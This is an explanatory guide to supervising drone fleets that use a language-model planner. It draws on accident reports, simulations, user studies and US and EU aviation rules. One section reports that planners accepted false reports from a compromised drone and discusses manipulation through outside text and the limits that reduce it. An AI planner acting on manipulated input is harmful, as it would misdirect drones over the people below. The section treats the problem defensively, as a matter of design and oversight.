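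A map error can be hard to detect because it may leave the plan internally consistent. If someone swaps the east and north coordinates, the pad at the north building moves from (40, 180) to (180, 40), about 198 metres away. All distances between points stay the same, so the planned routes look as far apart as they did before the swap. If the geofence comes from the same file, it moves with the routes.

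A program can catch the swap by comparing each drone's reported position while on its pad with the pad's position on the map. It has to check more than one drone, because B's pad is at (0, 0), which the swap doesn't change. The reported positions also must not pass through the same faulty conversion.

The missing-fork case in the tests by Yu and colleagues is an example of a mistaken belief about progress. The central model's error idled the whole team because no robot was making its own decisions, which could have kept the search going.

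The closest real case for updates involves onboard software. In December 2024, two Amazon drones crashed during tests in Oregon after their sensors mistook rain for the ground and the drones shut down their propellers more than 60 metres up. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reports that investigators found a software update had made the sensors more susceptible to rain. Amazon halted operations at sites in Arizona and Texas in January 2025.

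The operator should keep the planner on a fixed model version and test any new version on past requests before switching. Thirty requests are enough to reveal a large change but not a small one. A planner that errs on 1% of requests has a 74% chance of passing all thirty. With 300 requests, that chance falls to 5%, but someone has to collect the requests and judge the plans.

### One wrong setting in Orlando

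Two accidents show that shared settings and shared maps can cause harm even without a language-model planner. In the first, a drone injured a child at a December 2024 drone show in Orlando. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), investigators concluded in their final report that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the actual launch site.

The centre was about 5 metres off. The software used it to assign drones to flight paths, but the drones on the ground had not moved, so it matched drones with the wrong paths and several crossed during take-off. If every drone had instead flown 5 metres to one side, the distances between them would not have changed.

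The same setup contained other mistakes. The wrong heading moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change. Twelve days earlier, the company had reduced its standard geofence buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value.

About 48 drones came down, roughly a tenth of the fleet. The investigators found that the company had no formal process for independently checking critical settings before launch. It has since added more setup time, extra pilot training and a check by the chief pilot or a second-in-command.

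For a fleet with a central planner, the origin of the map plays the same role as the show's centre. Whoever checks it should measure it again at the site, because reading it off the laptop would only repeat any error. An update that misses some of the drones is also unsafe, so a program that reads the plan and fence back from the drones before take-off should also compare their map versions and hold the whole fleet until they all match.

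### One outdated scan in Arizona

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane near Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports, an independent website, reproduces the official records. This timeline combines NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), on the first drone, with NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), on the second:

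| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | A ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers put up a crane about 2 km from the drones' base |
| 09:47 | The first drone leaves |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |
| About midday | The next scan is due |

The crane reached about 60 metres, roughly the height at which the drones were meant to fly. Its operator felt the first impact, stopped work and was still assessing the strike when the second drone arrived. Nobody was injured. Neither record includes a probable cause or a reason the second flight went ahead.

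Both drones relied on a scan that was almost three hours old, so using a second aircraft did not protect against the first one's error. The gap between the flights didn't help either, because the first crash did not stop the second departure. The first drone's data ended at 09:49:03, more than seven minutes before the second left, so a rule that holds all launches on a route when a drone's data stop in mid-flight would have had time to stop the second launch. Such a rule would also ground drones whenever a radio link dropped, perhaps for several minutes each time.

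More frequent scans would find new obstacles sooner. If obstacles appear at random times, each goes undetected for an average of two and a half hours when scans are five hours apart, compared with 30 minutes when they are hourly. With hourly scans, the one at 08:58 would probably have found this crane, but the crew would have to do about five times as many scans.

Stopping the whole fleet costs money too. Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*, reported that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the day after the accident and planned to resume them the day after that.

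### A central planner with a poor radio link

Ullah and colleagues also tested what happens when messages between drones fail. Their 900 simulated episodes each lasted up to 40 seconds, with four defending drones and two or four intruders. The defence failed if any intruder entered the protected area.

In one team, a central planner, which the study calls the commander, ran on one of the drones and gave every drone its task. Conventional software controlled the movements. In the auction team, each drone's model could adjust that drone's bids within fixed limits, and an auction assigned the tasks. The independent team used the same bids without the auction. All three teams ran the same inexpensive model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

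Intruders got through in 32% of episodes with the central planner, 29% with independent drones and 15% with the auction, excluding episodes with falsified reports. The table shows how many percentage points each fault added compared with a working network, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Fault | Central planner | Auction | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages lost in bursts | +10 (−6 to +26) | 0 (−15 to +15) | +8 (−6 to +23) |
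| One drone sends false reports | +12 (−4 to +27) | +5 (−6 to +16) | +3 (−14 to +21) |
| Short radio range | +18 (+1 to +36) | −2 (−13 to +10) | +12 (−3 to +26) |

Messages lost at random, at the same average rate as in the bursts, changed each team's result by at most 2 points. For the central planner, only the increase with short radio range is clearly above zero. In that test, just 61% of the orders that would have changed a drone's task arrived. Drones in the auction team were out of contact more often, but each could still act on its own bids. This led to duplicated work, with two or more drones having the same task in 27% of checks, compared with none on a working network.

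Lost messages explain only part of the central planner's poor result, since intruders got through in a quarter of its episodes even on a working network. Its model sent a drone out to search in only 16 of 39,077 assignments. When one model gives all the orders, a tendency like this affects the whole fleet. The other teams ran the same model, but their fixed bidding formula gave searching a value of its own.

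When the same inexpensive model could freely change the formula's weights, the formula no longer protected the auction team, and intruders got through in 53% of episodes instead of 15%. A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did much better with the same control.

These results come from a fast contest in which orders have to change every few seconds. The simulation also paused while the models replied and gave every drone the exact positions of its teammates. The caretaker's drones photograph stationary roofs, so a late order usually does little more than delay the work. The study supports a central planner with a fallback that lets drones continue safely when orders stop arriving. It gives little reason to replace the planner on a small site.

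### Losing the planner

A model outage stops every drone if the model pilots them all, but it delays only new requests if the executor already holds an approved plan. The executor should run on a computer at the site so that it can keep tracking the drones if the internet connection fails.

A second planner can take over from the first, but the two must not run at the same time. In the simulation by Ullah and colleagues, if the drone running the planner was lost, the lowest-numbered remaining drone took over and planned from its own information. The study did not test the loss of drones separately, so its results don't show how well the takeover worked. Each drone accepted an order only if it was newer than the last one it had accepted. The caretaker's executor can use a similar rule by numbering the plans and accepting them from only one planner at a time.

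The backup also needs a different provider and connection, or the same outage may disable it too. For a small fleet, a form with a list of places and jobs is a cheaper backup. The caretaker picks "north roof" and "photograph", and the solver assigns a drone without using a language model. The form can't interpret unusual requests, but it works when no model is available.

### False or manipulated information

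A central planner may read requests, drone reports, map data and text from other services, and false information in any of them can affect orders to every drone. In the study by Ullah and colleagues, the central planner accepted at least one false report in 55 of the 60 episodes in which a compromised drone could send false reports. Intruders got through in 22 of those episodes, compared with 15 of 60 when all reports were honest.

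With GPT-6.1 Sol as the central planner, false reports got through in only 4 of 60 episodes with a compromised drone. The stronger model clearly helped in this test. But the false reports changed only the position of one intruder, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle a more careful attack or false instructions.

Access rules limit where an attack can come from. Ramos Silva and Burke ran DroneServer on a private network and gave each program its own permissions, so a program that may only read flight data cannot issue commands. They point out that a compromised computer inside the network defeats this boundary. The server also passes text from outside services to the model as data, which makes manipulation less likely but does not prevent it.

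Besides limits that the model can't change, such as the geofence, a fleet needs a limit on how much the model can change based on one report. For example, the model could change a drone's job based on that drone's report alone, but would need confirmation from another drone or a person before making a change for the whole fleet.

### Launching in stages

Many shared faults show up on the first flight, so the other drones can wait on their pads until it has produced a result. The gap between launches has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a problem. Suppose a wrong map becomes apparent 60 seconds after the first of ten drones takes off:

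| Gap between launches | Drones launched before anyone notices | Last drone leaves after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 min |
| 25 s | 3 | 3 min 45 s |
| 70 s | 1 | 10 min 30 s |

A faster option is to launch one drone, then three, then six, with 70 seconds between groups. The last group leaves after 2 minutes 20 seconds, and a fault that affects every flight still reaches only the first drone. If a fault affects one flight in four at random, there is a 32% chance that it affects none of the first four drones.

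The executor must launch each later group only after a good result from the previous one, such as a picture that shows the right roof. Spacing the launches only by time would have the weakness seen in Arizona. The later drones should also fly the same plan as the first, because if the program calls the planner again for each group, the first flight cannot reveal a mistake in the next plan.

After a change to the map, the geofence or the software, a trial flight with one drone is worth the battery charge and perhaps ten minutes. The drone can fly to two landmarks that are far apart, because a wrong heading is easier to see over a long distance. In Orlando, such a flight could have revealed the rotation, but not the crossing paths, which occurred only with several drones in the air. A trial also won't catch a mistake that the planner makes once in a hundred requests.

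### Limiting commands and checking maps

A command limit caps how many drones can move before someone has a chance to notice an error. The executor could let the planner start two drones every two minutes, and more only if the caretaker confirms. The limit has to count drones over time, because a planner limited to two drones per command could still move ten by sending five commands.

With ten drones, the last pair would then leave after eight minutes. That delay may be unacceptable in a rescue, so the owner can set a higher limit for urgent jobs in advance. Although the plan is released in steps, the solver should still allocate all ten drones together, because planning for each pair separately could lengthen the routes.

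A second map helps only if it comes from a different source. Two files based on the same survey will contain the same mistakes, and two old maps will both miss a new crane. The caretaker could compare the survey with a recent aerial photograph and walk the site before the first flight each day. These checks take staff time, and harmless differences will sometimes delay a flight, so it makes sense to compare only the points where an error would be dangerous, such as pads, fence corners and tall structures.

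### A stop that bypasses the model

The supervisor needs a way to stop the fleet when the planner is wrong, slow or offline. The stop command should bypass the model and go directly to the drones, preferably over a separate radio link. When Ramos Silva and Burke flew real drones, a safety pilot held a radio switch that could cut the motors, and they tested it on both of their satellite-guided aircraft. This setup worked for one drone at a time inside a netted cage.

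A single button to cut the motors of ten drones outdoors would create another shared failure, because it would drop all ten. A safer design has one button that stops further launches, another that makes the whole fleet hold or return, and a separate motor switch for each drone. The extra radios add expense and weight, and people have to practise using the controls.

A fleet-wide hold or return can also be dangerous. After the collisions in Orlando, the pilot decided that continuing the show was safer than pausing it and recovering the drones in mid-air, according to the NTSB. The remaining drones finished and landed without further incident. When the plan check simulates recalls before take-off, it should therefore include a fleet-wide hold. The operator should also test the stop with the planner's computer switched off, to make sure the stop doesn't depend on the system it is supposed to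 override.

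## Supervising many drones with few people

A stop button helps only if the supervisor notices in time that the fleet needs stopping, and a larger fleet leaves the supervisor less time to watch each drone. The number of drones one person can supervise, called the fan-out, may therefore limit the fleet's size before the planner does.

### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate fan-out from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to put it back on course.

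```
share of attention per drone = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)
fan-out = 1 / share of attention = neglect time / interaction time + 1
```

If a drone can fly alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, it takes up one eleventh of the supervisor's time, so the fan-out is 11. If it needs 2 minutes, the fan-out falls to 6. The "plus one" is the drone that has the supervisor's attention while the others fly alone.

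A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lets a person ignore it for longer, but the robot also gets less done.

Fan-out can also be measured directly, by adding robots until the results stop improving. Olsen and Wood studied this measurement in *Fan-out*, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that results in their simulated search levelled off at about eight robots per person. They expected the number to depend heavily on the task, so eight isn't a general limit. Results can also level off when the person could still supervise more robots but the task has no work for them, as when there are only two places to visit and a third robot is added.

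### Why the real number is lower

With 11 drones, the supervisor in the example is busy every minute, and the arrangement works only if the drones need help one after another. Suppose instead that each drone needs help at random, on average once every 11 minutes. When one needs help, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other ten will need it within the same minute. With five drones, the chance is 32%. A gust or a lost radio link can also trigger every alarm at once, and the supervisor would then reach the eleventh drone after ten minutes.

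Switching between drones takes time too. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, deciding what it should do and giving the instruction. Choosing and understanding take longer as the fleet grows, and Olsen and Goodrich think understanding the situation is probably the largest limit on fan-out. If each interaction took 6 seconds longer for every drone in the fleet, the example's fan-out would fall from 11 to 6.

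Software can choose which drone the supervisor attends to next, but it may choose badly. For example, an alarm based on lack of progress would keep sending the supervisor back to a drone with a broken motor, when the right decision is to give up on it. The supervisor may also need longer to understand a problem they did not select themselves.

The formula also assumes that the supervisor knows how long a drone can be left alone. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separate the time a robot can work by itself from the time a person thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the error grew with the gap between the two times. In the example, a supervisor who checks each drone after 4 minutes, although it could fly alone for 10, can look after only 5 drones. A supervisor who trusts a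 drone too much gets back to it after it has already gone wrong.

Supervisors also lose awareness of the whole fleet as it grows. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional drone pilots supervised simulated building inspections with fleets of up to 15 drones. The pilots wore headsets showing a miniature model of the site, and the researchers tested their knowledge of the mission and its safety. The pilots kept a good overview with 5 to 10 drones, but with more, they stopped following the fleet and mainly reacted to alerts.

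During the display's design, pilots reported that an early version, which zoomed in on a selected drone and followed it, made them lose sight of the wider mission. In the final version, the view moves more gently, and a pilot can fly only one drone by hand while the others continue by themselves. Six pilots are too few to establish how many drones one person can supervise, and real sites have problems that a simulation leaves out.

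Planning for a supervisor who is busy half the time gives a safer first estimate. In the example, that means five drones instead of 11, even where the law allows more.

### Less instructing and more checking

A planner removes much of the work of instructing drones. In reconnaissance simulations by Sautenkov and colleagues, an operator could instruct up to five drones with one sentence. The operator then gets back a collection of pictures to check.

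Each drone took a picture every 16 metres, and a small model on board reported those that seemed to show the incident. Missions produced a median of 37 reported pictures each. At an assumed ten seconds per picture, checking 37 takes 6 minutes 10 seconds. The flight takes about 6 minutes 30 seconds with three drones, so a supervisor who checks pictures as they arrive has almost no time for a second mission.

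Many of the pictures were false alarms. Precision, the share of reported pictures that really showed the incident, had a median between 0.57 and 0.95, depending on the type of incident. The table applies each value to 37 pictures, although the real number varied between missions:

| Incident | Precision | Correct pictures | False alarms | Time spent on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | 0.57 | 21 | 16 | 2 min 40 s |
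| House fire | 0.68 | 25 | 12 | 2 min |
| Vehicle collision | 0.74 | 27 | 10 | 1 min 40 s |
| Oil spill | 0.95 | 35 | 2 | 20 s |

The onboard model still saves a lot of work. If three drones flew equally long routes, they would produce about 440 pictures, and checking them would take 73 minutes.

Sautenkov and colleagues suggest ranking the reports, grouping neighbouring pictures and letting the operator adjust the reporting threshold. Grouping looks the most useful, because many correct pictures show the same fire. If the 37 pictures formed eight groups and the supervisor opened one from each, checking would take 80 seconds. A higher threshold would also shorten the list, but it could hide a real incident.

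Checking the reports can't reveal what the onboard model missed. In 6 of the 11 failed missions, a drone flew over the incident and the model did not report it. A supervisor who needs to be sure that nothing is burning should therefore also look at some of the pictures in which the model reported nothing, starting with the places where a fire would do the most harm.

### Four forms of oversight

A supervisor can approve every command, approve the whole plan, step in only when something goes wrong, or set limits before the flight. The comparison assumes the caretaker's plan format, with three lines per drone:

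| Form of oversight | Work for the supervisor | Delay | Errors a person can realistically catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every command | 9 approvals for three drones, 60 for twenty | A wait before every step | One clearly dangerous command, but rarely a conflict between drones |
| Approving the whole plan | One approval per request, with more to read as the fleet grows | One wait before take-off | A wrong roof or a missing job, but nothing that changes later |
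| Intervening by exception | Little until an alarm, then possibly several at once | None in normal flight; after an alarm, the time to understand it | Faults that trigger an alarm, but not a smooth flight to the wrong roof |
| Setting limits in advance | Mostly before the first flight | None | A badly drawn limit, if someone reviews it; afterwards a program does the checking |

Requiring a supervisor to approve every command works badly for a fleet. At five seconds each, 60 approvals take five minutes, and drones may have to hover while they wait. Since nearly all the commands will be correct, the supervisor is also likely to start approving them out of habit. Requiring approval makes sense for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as lowering a load.

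A person who approves the whole plan can catch mistakes that are visible at a glance, such as a route to the south roof when the caretaker asked for the north roof. Checking three routes on a map takes seconds, but twenty crossing routes are hard to read. For larger plans, the display could list each request beside its drone and destination, and leave separation and battery levels to the plan check.

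Two Danish research projects build operator approval into the planner. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* describes NAMUR, for search and rescue and firefighting, and PERSIST, for long-term monitoring of sites such as power plants. Their shared prototype is the five-agent planner mentioned earlier. The operator sees a preview of its commands and must confirm them before any drone moves. One of the agents then summarises what the system did and stores the summary, so that the system can work out what "it" means in a later command such as "now move it".

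The approval step fits NAMUR well, because an incident commander has to know who authorised a risky flight. It fits PERSIST less well, because one of that project's example tasks is estimating the fuel in a biomass pile every weekday at 2 pm. If each flight needed confirmation, staff would approve the same job about 260 times a year, and the request would look the same even on a day when a crane stood beside the pile. It would be better to approve the route once, set limits on wind, battery level and map age, and ask a person only when a flight falls outside those limits.

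Both projects are still at the prototype stage. The paper describes a position and a design, and does not measure how many errors the approval step catches. It bases its account of the practical needs on work with Danish and Spanish emergency services and with security staff at a power plant. In PERSIST, for example, a supervisor starting a shift has to find out what the drones did overnight and which problems remain.

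The paper also warns about relying on alarms. A strong alert can improve a supervisor's immediate response but narrow their attention, so they lose track of everything else. An alarm for drone B should therefore appear on the same map as drones A and C, and the display should show what those drones will do while the supervisor deals with B.

The caretaker can combine the four forms of supervision. Limits apply to every flight, the caretaker approves each new plan on a map, and alarms warn of problems during the flight. Lowering a load is the only action that needs separate confirmation. With three drones, the caretaker gives about one approval per request, and perhaps a second for the load.

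### Experiments with language-model planners

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested approval of the whole plan with ten drone operators, three of them novices. Each used four control methods in ten simulated disaster scenes with three drones. With the language-model system, an operator spoke or drew on a map, then received a summary of the plan, the model's reasoning and the code that would run. If the operator rejected the plan and gave a reason, the system wrote a new plan.

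The system cut completion time by about 64% and raised the success rate by 7% compared with a conventional command interface. Ji and colleagues also report a 42.9% drop in workload, measured with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire.

The saving is plausible, because the conventional method required operators to find coordinates, plan routes and set up sensors themselves. But lower workload doesn't show that people caught the planner's mistakes. An operator can approve a bad plan, and few rescue workers could find a fault by reading code, so Ji and colleagues go too far when they write that confirmation removes the risk of model errors during execution.

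A larger study comes closer to measuring what human checking adds. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated an accident at a chemical plant, where one operator supervised 40 robots, including 10 drones and 4 helicopters. A language model proposed the steps for each task, formal rules set the permitted order, and a solver assigned the robots.

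When the team removed the human check, plan quality, scored against experts' answers, fell from 9.8 to 5.9. The operator was therefore correcting a good deal, even with formal rules in place. The score combines every kind of correction, so it doesn't measure the share of errors the operator found.

To give that help, the operator made 140 inputs in 11 minutes, or one every 4.7 seconds, mostly to identify or confirm what the robots' cameras had found. Nobody could keep that up for a whole shift while also watching for unexpected events.

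The team also compared the system with manual planning in a study with 18 volunteers, 15 of them non-specialists. The non-specialists' planning time fell from 101 to 48 seconds, and the average number of inputs fell from 3.49 to 0.79. The abstract reports that "physiological stress" fell by 49%, but in the results this figure comes from the workload questionnaire. The stress estimate based on heart rate and skin measurements fell by 11%. Stress rose when a plan failed and the volunteer had to find another way to finish the task.

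Knowledge of the job also mattered. The three specialists corrected the system more often than the others (1.1 inputs on average, compared with 0.3) and ended with better plans (9.8 compared with 9.0). With only three specialists this is weak evidence, but it fits the role, since approval does little good if the person giving it can't tell a good plan from a bad one.

### One commander and a hundred robots

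The best-known field test of one person supervising a very large fleet is OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that sent swarms of small drones and ground robots through military training towns. It did not use a language model. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of one team's commanders at the final exercise in November 2021 and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

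The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a miniature of the town. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan in several parts, which the commander started one at a time. The commander could also give new orders, such as to survey a building, and a program picked suitable vehicles nearby. This resembles the caretaker's system, except that the commander chose orders from a menu.

A program used data from body sensors and a microphone to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 estimates, 377 (3%) were above the threshold for overload.

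The job was easier than the figure of a hundred robots suggests. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on it for about four years, and some of the robots were simulated. On the day when visitors watched, the commander had 91 real vehicles and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The total reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated vehicles.

The commanders also had few pictures to judge, because the vehicles could automatically read the printed tags that stood in for people, weapons and other finds. Adams and colleagues note that less reliable recognition could increase the workload. Having to check 37 uncertain pictures per mission would have changed a commander's work substantially.

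The workload estimate also lacks a direct measurement of visual workload. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team used a model to estimate it. One commander thought visual work made up 35% of the total load, while the other thought it was 20%.

The moments of overload are more informative than the average. The longest lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, during a shift in which the radio network kept failing. Hardly any real vehicles were flying, but the commander was trying to give orders through a system that did not respond. On the visitors' day, 16% of the estimates indicated overload while the visitors watched, and 5% did after they left. Early in that shift, many vehicles blocked each other near the launch area, and the commander stepped in sooner than usual to clear them.

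Both commanders found it tiring to select vehicles one by one. In one shift, the program that assigned vehicles did not distinguish real drones from simulated ones, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could start a real drone near the safety crew. At another point, position data arrived at least half a minute late, which the commander described as "flying blind".

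A fleet with a language-model planner should have enough staff to handle its most difficult fifteen minutes. If the planner fails, the supervisor shouldn't have to assign twenty drones by hand. A solver with a simple input form can keep assigning jobs, and drones without orders can return home. The display should also show how old each drone's reported position is.

Adding a second supervisor doesn't halve the work. In the last shift, the two commanders divided the town between them. One found the work easier, but the other found it harder because of the extra talk and because it was unclear who had caused events near the boundary.

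### Counting everyone who works on the fleet

The number of drones per supervisor, as in "one person, one hundred robots", leaves out other staff. In OFFSET, team members watched the vehicles for safety, ran the program that passed on orders and changed batteries. A mission of several hours depended on these battery changes because the drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes.

The number of robots per operator can differ just as much between a simulation and a real site. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, one operator supervised 40 robots. In their real trial, in a model plant of 16 by 14 metres, three operators supervised eight robots, two of which were drones. Each operator had fewer than three robots on average and still stepped in 16 times in ten minutes.

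Drone shows have far more drones per person because the drones follow fixed paths and nobody gives them new jobs. The show in Orlando had a pilot and a crew for 500 drones, and the pilot could not have rescued falling drones one at a time. For delivery drones, the count of people should also include ground crews, like the one that scanned for obstacles in Arizona.

Changing batteries can by itself limit how many drones one person can run. If the caretaker wanted ten drones in continuous use, each would fly for 25 minutes and then need a 3-minute battery change. The ten changes would take 30 minutes in every 28-minute cycle, which is more than one person could manage. Charging pads remove this work, but a drone can't fly while it charges, so the owner needs more drones.

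Anyone comparing products should ask how many drones were in the air at once, who else was on duty and what happened when two drones needed help at the same time. A drones-per-person figure from a fleet that repeats the same delivery route is a poor guide to a search, where every picture may need a decision.

The owner can also test the supervisor before adding drones, for example by showing 200 practice plans on the normal display without flying any drones. Twenty of the plans would contain a planted mistake, such as a wrong roof, a missing job or an old map. A supervisor who finds 16 of the 20 has a catch rate of 80%, although with so few mistakes the true rate could be from about 58% to 92%. If the planner makes a serious mistake in 1% of missions, a supervisor with an 80% catch rate would miss two bad plans in every thousand.

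The test should put the supervisor under the same time pressure as a working day, and the owner should repeat it with plans for more drones. If the supervisor finds 80% of the mistakes in plans for three drones but only 50% in plans for ten, the larger fleet needs a clearer display, smaller plans or another person.

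## Getting permission to fly and settling who is responsible

Aviation law limits how many drones one pilot may fly, so a company needs permission to fly a fleet under one supervisor, even if that supervisor can manage it. The company has to show the regulator that its drones will keep apart, stay inside the permitted area and come down safely when something fails. The permit names people who are responsible for the flights, but it doesn't settle who is to blame or who pays when a plan goes wrong.

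### One pilot and several drones in the United States

Small commercial drones in the US fly under a rule called Part 107. One section, reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, bars anyone from acting as remote pilot of more than one drone at a time. Another requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. A company that wants to depart from either must apply for a waiver from the FAA, the aviation regulator.

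According to the FAA's *Part 107 Waivers*, applicants must identify the risks of their operation themselves and explain how they will reduce them. The FAA rejects applications that leave this out. It aims to decide within 90 days, and cancels an application if the applicant doesn't answer a request for more information within 30 days.

FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Safety Explanation Guidelines and Guiding Questions* (2023) lists twelve questions about flying several drones. The caretaker's company could answer the main ones with evidence like this:

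| What the FAA asks | Evidence the company could offer |
|---|---|
| How does the system stop its own drones from colliding? | Results of the pair check on past plans, and a separate height for each drone |
| How does each drone stay inside the area? | A test of the geofence in each autopilot |
| How can the pilot stop every drone? | A test of the stop button with the planner's computer switched off |
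| How will the pilot know that one drone has failed? | A recording of the alarm in a practice flight |
| What if several fail at once? | A simulated recall of the whole fleet |
| What if communications fail? | A flight in which someone cuts the radio link |

None of the twelve questions covers how the routes were written. Since applicants have to identify their own risks, a company that uses a language-model planner should raise the subject itself.

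The number of drones in a waiver varies with the conditions attached to it:

- FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) allows Flying Lion, a Californian company, up to four drones per pilot. The pilot doesn't have to see them, but they must all be within the 180 degrees in front of the pilot.
- FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) allows Ryent, a company in Michigan, up to six out of sight.
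- FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2023) allows another holder up to 20, but only in daylight, with an observer and with nobody in the area except the people taking part.
- AVweb's *FAA Approves Inspection Drone Swarms* reports a waiver for Percepto, an Israeli company, to fly up to 30 inspection drones per pilot out of sight.

Approvals for four drones are becoming routine. Player and Stoltz, two employees of the drone maker Skydio, write in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* that the Las Vegas police received one in September 2025 and the New York Power Authority received a similar one in January 2026. The FAA has since created a faster process for public safety organisations.

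These figures are legal ceilings for particular operations. They don't measure how many drones a supervisor can look after.

### How a waiver limits a language-model planner

Ryent's waiver shows how the usual conditions would affect the caretaker's system. It requires preplanned routes, which the pilot sets as waypoints before the flight and the drones follow automatically. A plan that the model writes and the supervisor approves before take-off seems to meet this condition, but one that the model rewrites in flight may not. The company could reduce the doubt by having a person draw an approved route to each roof in advance and letting the planner choose only among those routes. It should still ask the FAA, because the waiver doesn't mention language models.

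The waiver also ties the operation to the drone model and flight management system in the application. Adding a planner would probably change the operation enough to need an amendment. Adding a seventh drone of the same make, or a drone of a different make, such as one with a winch, would probably need one too, even though the software may require only one more line in the register.

Without observers on the ground, Ryent's drones also generally have to stay below 200 feet (61 metres) unless a tall structure stands close by. With the lowest level at 30 metres and 15 metres between levels, only three drones can each have their own level, at 30, 45 and 60 metres. Six drones would need levels up to 105 metres, so some would have to share a level and keep apart in another way.

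Two conditions require that a failure in one system not endanger the other drones, and that each drone have an independent way to recover safely inside the area if the command link fails. It is unclear whether a shared planner counts as a system under the first condition, but the company would be wise to assume it does.

The company has to make a test flight after a change that could noticeably affect how a drone flies. A new version of the language model changes where a drone goes but not how it handles, so this condition may not cover it. The company needs its own rule for testing model updates.

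The waiver names one person who is responsible to the FAA for safe operation. It doesn't suspend state law, so an injured visitor can still sue a company that followed all of its conditions.

### The proposed Part 108

The FAA wants to replace most waivers for out-of-sight flights with a general rule, Part 108. It published a proposal on 7 August 2025. In January 2026 it took further comments on which aircraft must give way and how they make their positions known (FAA, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*). It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 without making the text public, according to Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026).

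The legal deadline for the final rule was 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The day after the deadline passed, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under review. Part 107 and its waivers therefore still apply, and everything known about the roles in Part 108 comes from the proposal.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two roles. The **operations supervisor** is responsible for the company's overall safety, training and compliance. The **flight coordinator** watches the aircraft and steps in when necessary. Previous sections called the person who does this second job the supervisor. Neither role requires a pilot's certificate.

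The aviation lawyer Nilsson (2025) points out in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that the proposal moves responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. The company may not give a coordinator more drones than that person can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions. This is a better test than a fixed number because it requires the company to plan for two drones needing help at once. The FAA would still judge proposals to fly several drones case by case.

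Under the proposal, coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system instead of steering the drones. That sounds close to the caretaker's arrangement, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that many companies objected because the proposal would rule out traditional control by a pilot. It would also end new Part 107 waivers for out-of-sight flights, so a company that applies for one now should expect to move to the new rule later.

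### Europe starts from the risk of the flight

In the European Union, an out-of-sight flight normally falls into the "specific" category, and the company needs an authorisation from its national aviation authority. The usual way to apply is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It works in steps:

1. Score the risk to people on the ground, from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below.
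2. Lower the score if the company takes recognised precautions.
3. Classify the risk of meeting a piloted aircraft.
4. Combine the two into a level from I to VI, which sets how much evidence the company must provide on training, maintenance, equipment and procedures.

Suppose each of the caretaker's drones is less than a metre across and flies at under 25 metres per second. The site has 40 people outdoors in a tenth of a square kilometre, or 400 people per square kilometre, which gives a ground score of 4 in version 2.5 of the method. With a low air risk, the operation is at level III. If the company keeps everyone except the flight team out of the area, the ground score falls to 1 and the operation drops to level II.

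The ground score describes one aircraft. With three drones, a single planner error could put all three above the same people, so the application should deal with shared failures separately.

SORA doesn't settle how far anyone may rely on a language model. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, addresses this in its draft Concept Paper Issue 03. Ramos Silva and Burke report that the draft isn't binding and is the only guidance from a regulator that covers language models.

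The draft treats a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component, because the company that uses it can't control how it was designed. It allows such a model only up to assurance level D, the lowest level with any requirements. Aviation engineers grade software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The model also must not contribute to any hazard worse than a "slight degradation".

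This is a strict condition for a planner. If sending a drone to the wrong roof could seriously injure someone, the company has to ensure that every roof the planner can choose is safe to fly to at that moment, or have something other than the model rule out the unsafe ones. Arguing that the model will usually choose the right roof isn't enough. With either safeguard, a planner error may waste a flight, but it shouldn't hurt anyone.

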